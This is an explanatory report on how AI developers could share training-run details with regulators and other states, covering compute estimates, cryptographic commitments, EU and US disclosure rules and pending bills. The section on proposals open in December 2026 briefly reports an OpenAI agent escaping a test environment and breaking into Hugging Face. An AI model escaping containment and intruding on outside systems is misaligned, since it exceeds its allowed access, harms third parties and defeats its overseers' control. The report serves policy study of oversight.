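# Sharing AI training-run details with oversight bodies: information security and zero-knowledge proofs

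## What is a training run, and which of its details are secret?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The largest runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the companies that run them keep most of the details secret. Governments, independent evaluators and rival states may all want some of those details. A regulator may have to decide whether a planned run is safe enough to start, and a state that has signed an agreement limiting AI development will want to know whether the other signatories are complying. Developers, meaning the companies or states that carry out the runs, have good reasons to withhold the details, because the same records contain trade secrets, personal data and facts that would help an attacker. Research on reconciling these interests is young. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and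 colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that explicitly studied how to verify work on the most capable, or frontier, models.

### How a developer trains a large model

Leading models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. The weights (or parameters) hold what the model has learned. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect.

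Work starts with the data. Developers collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and unwanted content, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then comes pre-training, which gives the model its broad knowledge by repeating one operation, the gradient step, hundreds of thousands of times. The chips take a batch of text, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software scores the errors as a single number, the loss, and works out for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the weight's gradient. The software then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version:

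new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses and adjusts during the run. Most practical methods also keep a running record of past gradients, called the optimizer state, and anyone who wants to resume or repeat a stretch of training needs both it and the weights. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can go back after a fault or test a half-trained model.

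The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures that show the scale of one of its training runs. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model in the series has 1.6 trillion weights, but only 49 billion are active for any one token, because the model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least about 350,000 gradient steps.

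A run's size is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies a rule of thumb that the total is about 6 × N × T, where N is the number of active weights and T is the number of tokens. The six is the number of operations per weight for each token, roughly two for the prediction and four for the gradients. For DeepSeek's larger model, the rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure is rough because the rule suits networks that use all their weights for every token, and it leaves out everything after pre-training.

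Total training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they actually reached. *EngGPT2* (2026) does this for a much smaller model. Pre-training took about 23 days on up to 512 chips, which averaged 21% of their peak speed, and the whole run used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some fifty times the estimate for DeepSeek's model. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Longer runs explain only part of this growth, since a separate Epoch AI analysis found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI also judged that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because hardware and algorithms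 improve while the developer waits.

In post-training, developers make the general model useful by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding good answers. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. By most accounts, post-training uses less compute than pre-training, but an overseer cannot safely ignore it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model.

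### Who might oversee a run, and when

An oversight party is anyone entitled to information about a run. It may be a regulator with the power to demand documents, a government safety institute that tests models, an outside evaluator working under contract, or another state. These parties can use what they learn in very different ways. A domestic regulator is bound by its own country's confidentiality law, whereas a rival state may be running a competing AI programme. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) sorts information by recipient, treating governments, independent experts and other developers separately. Some items are hard to sort this way. For example, details of a good method for making models behave safely would help other developers reduce risk, but might also help them build stronger models.

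Timing affects the decision as much as the recipient does. Before a run starts, there are no weights to test, so the overseer has only the developer's plans and forecasts for compute, data, capabilities and security. After training but before release, evaluators can test the model directly, but someone could also steal it, and the developer may already be using it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how frontier companies first use their most advanced models internally, for weeks or months, before a possible public release. A rule that applies only at release therefore does not cover that period.

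This is the main argument for reviewing runs earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path on which companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs and later, as risks rose, submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. The paper notes that companies already do extensive planning and internal checks before such runs, so they should have something to show. The argument against earlier review is that capability forecasts are uncertain, so a regulator could block a harmless run or approve a dangerous one. Evaluators can partly address this problem by testing checkpoints during training.

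### Three kinds of sensitive detail

It helps to sort the details by who would suffer if they got out.

Leaks of commercial details hurt the developer. These details include the architecture, the training recipe (the learning rates, batch sizes, data mixture and many small fixes that make a run succeed), the sources of the data, the cost and the planned release date. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a competitor who learns what worked can avoid part of that cost. The recipe is also short. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the model's dimensions, the training schedule and the fixes for instability in about three pages. One of those fixes amounts to keeping certain internal values between −10 and 10. DeepSeek chose to publish this, but a company that had kept it secret could have lost it through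 one photograph or one employee who remembered it.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Transferring them at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. Their size is therefore only a modest protection against theft, though it gives defenders some traffic to notice. Weights matter for security as well as commerce because anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

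Other security details are much smaller, such as the location of a computing cluster, the layout of its defences and the names of staff with access. All of these would help a thief or a saboteur. Between states, even simple totals are sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

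Training sets contain posts, pictures and records about individuals, many of whom never knew about or agreed to this use, so disclosing the data can harm people who have no say in the decision. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) reviews studies in which models memorised part of their training data, so that users could infer facts about individuals or even reconstruct whole training examples. South adds that definitions of memorisation vary, which makes the harm hard to measure. Because models can memorise training data, a developer who shares a model's weights may also be sharing some personal data, even without sharing the dataset.

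Facts that look harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a developer tells a regulator only the total compute of a run and the number of tokens. The regulator can rearrange the rule of thumb to estimate the number of active weights. Dividing 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by six times 33 trillion tokens gives 49 billion, a central fact about the architecture that the developer had not disclosed.

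### Claims that need checking

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) observes that decision-makers often lack the information they need to judge whether to intervene. A developer's own statement adds little to that information, because a dishonest developer can make the same statement as an honest one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise concluded that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

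A developer might claim that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to a model. The estimate for DeepSeek's pre-training is about 3% below that level, so small errors matter. To check the claim, an overseer would want the number of active weights, the number of tokens, the compute used for post-training and some assurance that no further training took place. Verifying each item means looking at the architecture, the data or the cluster's logs. Under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer applying to start a run would submit a full specification of the architecture and training data and mark which parts are proprietary. This would give the regulator a lot of information to check, which a spy in its office could steal.

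The difficulty is greater between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses repeating part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust, and identifies the need for access to code as a major downside. It warns that, in some futures, such information could be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons.

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover, here the developer, makes a claim and tries to show that it is true, and the verifier checks it. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier a government body or a third party. Neither has to trust the other. The verifier worries that the prover is lying, while the prover worries that the verifier will use the check to learn more than was agreed. Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality-preserving"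 for methods that protect corporate intellectual property, state secrets and the privacy of people in the data, which covers all three kinds of harm above.

### Fixing data without showing it

Much of the technical work starts by pinning down the prover's data so that the prover cannot alter them later without being noticed. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In the auditing method of *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the checking software hashes the saved weights and optimizer state and rejects them unless the hashes match those recorded earlier.

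A commitment is a short published value that fixes data without revealing it. A hash of the data alone fixes it but may not hide it. If a developer published the hash of the number of layers in its model, an outsider could hash 1, 2, 3 and so on, and find the match almost at once. The developer therefore combines the data with a long random number before hashing. To open the commitment later, it gives the verifier the data and the random number, and the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with the published value.

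*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that one party carries out for another, requires the trainer to commit to the record of the whole run before anyone selects the parts to audit. A trainer who knew the selection in advance could do those parts honestly and invent the rest.

If the developer commits to a dataset by hashing it all at once, the verifier needs the whole dataset to check any piece of it. A Merkle tree avoids this problem. For a dataset of 1,048,576 (2^20) samples, the developer adds a random number to each sample and hashes it, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. The developer keeps pairing and hashing until, after 20 rounds of pairing, a single hash remains, called the root. The developer publishes only the root.

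Later the verifier asks whether a certain sample was in the set. The developer supplies the sample, its random number and 20 hashes, one for the neighbour at each level of the tree. The verifier hashes the sample with its random number, joins the result to the first neighbour and hashes again, repeating this up the tree. If the last value equals the published root, the sample was in the committed set, because a forger would have needed two different inputs with the same hash. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other million samples.

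Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof that a sample belongs to its Merkle tree. If DeepSeek had cut its 33 trillion tokens into samples of 4,096 tokens, it would have had about 8 billion samples, and 33 hashes would have been enough to prove that any one of them was in the dataset. However, the tree proves only membership. A developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one, and a verifier who wants to know that no sample contains medical records would have to open them all. Zero-knowledge proofs aim to avoid this kind of exposure by proving a statement without revealing the data behind it.

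## What are oversight parties told before a training run starts?

Governments currently learn about training runs mostly from documents that developers write, and few of those documents are due before a run begins. The European Union requires developers to report planned runs above a certain size, but the report can contain little more than one number. The United States had a broader federal reporting requirement for about fifteen months before dropping it.

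### The Seoul promises and Belfield's eight items

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Two of these are relevant to training runs, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to explain publicly how they were doing this, and to share details they could not publish with trusted parties such as their home governments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments (2024).

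A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, so OpenAI would share information with the US government and Zhipu.ai with the Chinese government. Neither company promises anything to the other's government. The text also sets no penalties, no deadline for informing a government and no list of facts to share. A company could assess a run in advance, keep the result to itself and still argue that it had shared what was appropriate.

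Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to fill in the missing list. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposed eight items that a company could share before a frontier run:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute, in FLOP
- a description of the pre-training data, such as how much biological sequence data it contains and what the company has done to keep out poisoned data
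- the expected capability level, and whether the model will come close to any risk threshold
- how the company will monitor progress, capabilities and risks during the run
- the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of each cluster
- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures in place
- which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how long

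Belfield's first reason for sharing is that it gives governments advance warning. Until recently, they often heard of a powerful new model only when the company announced it. With a few months' notice, a safety institute can reserve staff to test the model, and a national cyber agency can help defend the cluster during the run. Belfield also argues that early statements make companies easier to hold to account, since anyone can later compare the testing a company promised with what it carried out. Governments also want to know that nobody is conducting a secret run on their territory.

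Regulators can check several of the items against each other. Researchers have found that model performance improves fairly predictably with compute and data, a pattern they call scaling laws. A regulator who knows a run's length, compute and dataset size can check whether the developer's capability forecast fits. This would catch careless or hasty misreporting, but it would be less effective against a determined liar, who could use the same formulas to invent consistent figures. The check also has a drawback for honest developers, because total compute and dataset size together reveal the number of active weights.

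Belfield considers three objections. The first is that reporting is a burden, and Belfield answers that writing up what companies already know would cost a small fraction of a frontier run. The second is that disclosure might help attackers. Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only that its security meets its commitments, and tell its government which measures it has taken. The third objection, commercial sensitivity, is harder to answer. Competitors could infer release plans from dates and costs from compute, and companies often treat their datasets as a competitive advantage. Belfield leaves these cases to a weighing of costs and benefits, so the list of what a company could share doesn't settle how much the public should see, or whether these are the right facts for a regulator's decision.

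### The EU's notice of a planned run

EU law requires developers to disclose one of the eight items before a run. The EU's AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could have large effects across the EU, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

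Those last words cover runs that have not started. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies can and should estimate the compute for a large pre-training run in advance, because they allocate chips before it starts. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week clock. A developer that completes its estimate a few days before launch could still lawfully send the notice after training has begun, and it does not have to wait for a reply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading.

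In the notice, the developer gives its estimate of the compute to two significant figures and describes how it arrived at it. It need not give the dates, the cluster's location, a description of the data or a capability forecast. A developer that wants to avoid the systemic-risk label has reason to reveal much more, because it must show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises such a developer to include the architecture, the number of weights, the number of training examples and the training techniques.

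A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, but it should keep monitoring its compute. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model like DeepSeek's, whose pre-training falls just short of the threshold, could cross it with a modest amount of post-training. The developer also makes the estimate itself, and a small change in its counting method could decide whether it has to notify.

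Belfield's earlier paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that lawmakers use compute as a trigger because a developer can know it in advance, whereas a model's capabilities often become clear only after training. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and can adjust the threshold as technology changes. It may need to do so often, because at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, leading runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about seventeen months. Grok 4's training compute was about fifty times the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers over time, but it can miss a capable model trained with unusually little compute. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, but it must first learn that the model exists.

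### What the EU learns during a run and at release

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company that signs the code must finish a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of its notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits risk, and it includes forecasts of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Since a frontier run lasts weeks or months, the AI Office may well receive the framework partway through the run. From it, the AI Office learns about the company's procedures but rather little about the run.

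During training, signatories carry out light evaluations at points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. The code's reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. A company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights, and within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties can apply to a half-trained model because the Commission treats a model's life as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run.

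The fullest account, the Model Report, is due only when the company places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office agrees. It covers risks, tests, safeguards and security. It must also describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced versions may differ. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office may therefore get its best early view of a company's next run from the company's report on its previous model.

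Other details stay with the developer until the AI Office asks for them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source developers, must keep documentation of the architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy used. These duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, which the Commission interprets to include internal use that is essential to a service for customers or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered.

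Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine developers for false or misleading answers. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code.

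These are substantial powers, but the Commission has to decide to use them. No official routinely checks the compute figure in a notice, and a developer that falsely reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the notification threshold, files no notice. An inspector would begin with the developer's own logs. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, describes verification as a challenge for both declared and undeclared runs.

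### The United States: a lapsed federal duty and state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further than the EU does now. Companies had to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing training of models above 10^26 FLOP. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, they also had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule took effect. Even under the order, the government relied on what companies reported.

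Federal oversight has since returned in a different form and at a later stage. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Participation is formally voluntary, and federal agencies are to develop a classified process for testing the models. In September, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Auditors with access to a company's plans might learn of a training run before it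 starts, whereas the June review begins after a model already exists.

State law fills part of the gap. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and the larger developers must include summaries of their risk assessments.

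SB 53 also covers some activity before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not require anyone to announce a planned run or undergo an audit. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

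New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The main duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The California and New York laws require companies to explain their general approach to risk, but an official reading those explanations would not necessarily learn that a company was about to start its largest run.

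### Proposals open in December 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models the agent used was an internal prototype, which no release-stage rule would have covered. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Both limits would probably exclude the breach that prompted the bill. The bill's threshold is more than $100 million of training compute at US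 cloud prices, so the amount of compute needed to reach it would rise as chips became cheaper.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. Saxena reports that these duties would depend on what a system can do, whereas WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources. WLRN adds that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". To use that power before a run, the secretary would need to know about the run, but the reported duties do not include advance notice. Trahan has since proposed a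 revision that would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills because it sets no binding safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would see evidence for every covered model, but only after training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see a run being planned and ask about it before it started, without relying entirely on a written report. Most of the draft's measures would not begin for 18 months. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

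The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government the most direct access to developers' secrets. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details on request, and could not deploy a model without taking part. The department could then check claims about a training run against the underlying material. But it would also hold copies of material that thieves might want, so protecting those copies would be as important as having the power to demand them.

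In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause that would override some state laws.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to stop risky training. He also proposed a pause of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The pause would give evaluators time to examine the plans for the next run. Someone other than the developer would have to judge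 when a model counted as much stronger.

None of these proposals is law. Obernolte told Saxena in September that Congress could combine several of the AI bills and vote on them in December. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

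Under the EU and state rules now in force, developers estimate their own compute, rate their own risks and write the account that officials read. Officials can sometimes punish false statements, but they have to detect them first.

| Rule | Trigger | Facts disclosed | Recipient | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024, voluntary) | Work on frontier models; no compute threshold | Safety framework; further detail "as appropriate" | Public; home government | No checking procedure |
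| EU AI Act: notice | Planned or actual training above 10^25 FLOP, for a model meant for the EU market | Compute estimate and method | European Commission | No routine check; Commission can demand records and impose fines |
| EU Code of Practice: framework | Within four weeks of notice | Risk procedures; forecasts of higher-risk models | AI Office | AI Office can ask for evidence |
| EU Code of Practice: incident reports | Serious incident, including during training | Causes, harm and response | AI Office; national authorities where relevant | AI Office can follow up |
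| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | Placing the model on the market | Risks, tests, security, six-month plans | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Usually outside evaluators; AI Office can test the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Planned or ongoing training above 10^26 FLOP | Training activity, security, test results | Federal government | Mostly self-reported |
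| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The model, for testing | Federal agencies | Yes, government tests |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, release report, internal-use risks, incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | No audit; attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act (main duties from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety protocols, incidents | Public; state oversight office | Oversight office; attorney general can sue |
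| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Reports differ: system capability or company size | Model information, risk plans, incidents | Public; new federal regulator | Yes, licensed private assessors |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Before release of an advanced model | Evidence for approval | New federal regulator | Yes, before approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Development at covered companies | What evaluators on site can see | New federal regulator | Yes, government evaluators |
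| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, on request | Code, data, weights, architecture | Department of Energy | Yes, government testing |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Frontier models | Results of outside evaluations | Evaluators and federal government | Yes, unlicensed evaluators |
| Amodei's plan (2026) | Frontier development, including training | Risk assessments; what evaluators inside laboratories see | Evaluators and government | Yes, outside tests and resident evaluators |

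## Which facts does a decision-maker need, and in how much detail?

An official deciding about a training run could ask the developer for anything from one number to all of its files. The EU's notice of a planned run contains little more than one number, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let a US department demand code, data, weights and architecture. A compute figure alone gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do. A complete set of files is more than an agency's staff can read, and it could be stolen from the agency as well as from the developer.

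In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, a set of comments on California's draft AI policy report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) use "scoping" to mean choosing which models a rule covers. They argue that different policies need different criteria. A rule against algorithmic discrimination, for example, concerns its own set of systems and companies. Scoping a disclosure or proof means deciding which runs it should cover, and also which facts about those runs, how precisely, and for whom.

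### Runs, facts, precision and recipients

Most rules select runs by training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice because compute correlates with capability and risk, and because outsiders can check it without learning much about how the model was trained. Critics point out that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that figure, but Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also avoid a large run by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that a model's capabilities depend increasingly on the software around it.

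These objections count heavily against using compute to decide what safeguards a developer must adopt, but less against using it to decide who must report, because few other facts are available before a run starts. Still, each additional run above the threshold adds to the confidential material an agency must protect.

The facts a decision-maker needs depend on the decision. A safety institute that wants to reserve testers needs a date and a rough idea of the model's abilities, whereas a treaty partner needs to know whether the other parties are complying with a limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several kinds of claim worth checking, including properties of a training run, the safety tests and mitigations applied, evaluation results and the amount of compute available. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes audits that would examine the content of the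 training data, the effective compute and the design of training experiments. The case for including training data is fairly strong, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering the data kept models from developing dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge about biological threats.

An official could test whether a fact is needed by asking what decision would change if it were different. A cyber agency defending a cluster needs to know its location, but a regulator judging whether the finished model will be dangerous probably does not.

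Developers can also report the same fact more or less precisely. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that developers report compute as a number, including any later fine-tuning, but describe their training data only coarsely. It warns that demanding detailed information about datasets would provoke major pushback and could delay the registry. On the EU Code of Practice's form for documenting models, developers give the size of the training data twice, once to at least one significant figure and once to at least two, according to a partial copy published by Dastra, a compliance company.

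An overseer needs more precision the closer the true figure is to the threshold. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so one significant figure is enough for a planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But the estimate for DeepSeek's pre-training, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would round to 1 × 10^25, and the regulator could not tell whether the run was above or below the threshold.

Different recipients also need different facts. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities, companies that build products on the model, or some combination of these. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* covers a separate summary that every developer must publish, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* says that publishers want to know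 which web domains a developer crawled, while people who use a company's email or social media service want to know whether it trained on their data. Start-ups looking for data to license would benefit from knowing the sources, even without seeing the data.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a general way to think about these choices. It uses "structured transparency" to mean a flow of information that follows agreed standards about who should be able to know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with it. For example, a secret ballot reveals the total but keeps each person's vote private, and a bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard know that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. An equivalent for training runs would let an official confirm that a run stays below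 a limit without learning anything about how the developer built the model.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI and describes four obstacles. One of them, the copy problem, is that once a regulator holds a copy of the training recipe, the developer has no technical means of stopping the regulator's staff from passing it on or using it for something else. The law may punish a leak, but only after the recipe is no longer secret.

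The bundling problem arises because people often need other information before they can believe the fact they want. A bartender only needs to know whether a customer is old enough to drink, but has to look at the whole driving licence because a card that read only "over 18" would be worthless as evidence. Likewise, a regulator who wants one compute figure may have to examine the model's architecture and the cluster's logs to trust it.

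The edit problem is that whoever stores the information can alter it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell. For instance, a developer could delete a week of logs. Cryptographic commitments help if the developer makes them early enough.

An independent auditor could deal with all of this by reading the logs and passing on only the compute figure. But the auditor would then know more than the regulator, and someone would have to oversee the auditor. This recursive oversight problem is particularly awkward in AI because only a few competing developers train the largest models.

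OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* adds that some bundling of facts is artificial. People with power sometimes bundle facts because it suits them, as when a website requires an email address before showing an article. Similarly, an agency that needs only a yes/no answer might insist on the full file because that is more convenient for its staff.

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five components. A compute check shows what each would involve:

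- Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it. A program might add up the developer's logs while the regulator sees only the total.
- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the hidden information, for example from the total to the number of weights.
- Input verification lets the recipient confirm where the information came from. Here, the logs would have to come from the real cluster.
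- Output verification lets the recipient confirm that the program carried out the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement, such as whether the regulator can add a question without the developer's consent.

These components can conflict, since checking a result usually means looking at what produced it. Zero-knowledge proofs ease that conflict, but they do not protect output privacy, because the verifier still receives the result and can draw conclusions from it. None of these tools can determine which question to ask. Trask and colleagues deliberately focus on how to enforce an information flow after someone has defined it, and they expect communities with different values to define it differently.

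### One planned run at four levels of detail

A developer planning to train a model with 600 billion active weights on 80 trillion tokens would need about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token (6 × 600 billion × 80 trillion). The developer could describe its expected compute, its dataset and the model's expected capability in a full file, as a range, or with a yes/no answer, which it might also prove.

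| Fact | Form | What recipients gain | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected compute | Full file: chip schedule, architecture, token count | A regulator can recalculate the total | Number of weights, cost, likely finishing date |
| | Range: 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | A regulator can see which rules apply; a safety institute can plan for a large model | Rough cost |
| | Yes/no: above 10^26 FLOP? Yes | The public learns that a very large run is coming | That the developer can afford one |
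| | Proved yes/no | A rival state can rely on the answer for the plan the developer committed to | Same as the unproved answer |
| Dataset content | Full file: all 80 trillion tokens | Evaluators can search for anything | Personal data, sources, cleaning methods |
| | Range: 0.1% to 1% biological sequence data | A safety institute knows whether to prepare biology tests | A hint about the model's specialities |
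| | Yes/no: did the developer apply an agreed biothreat filter? Yes | A regulator has a statement it can enforce | That the filter was in use |
| | Proved yes/no | A rival state can rely on the answer without seeing the data | Same as the unproved answer |
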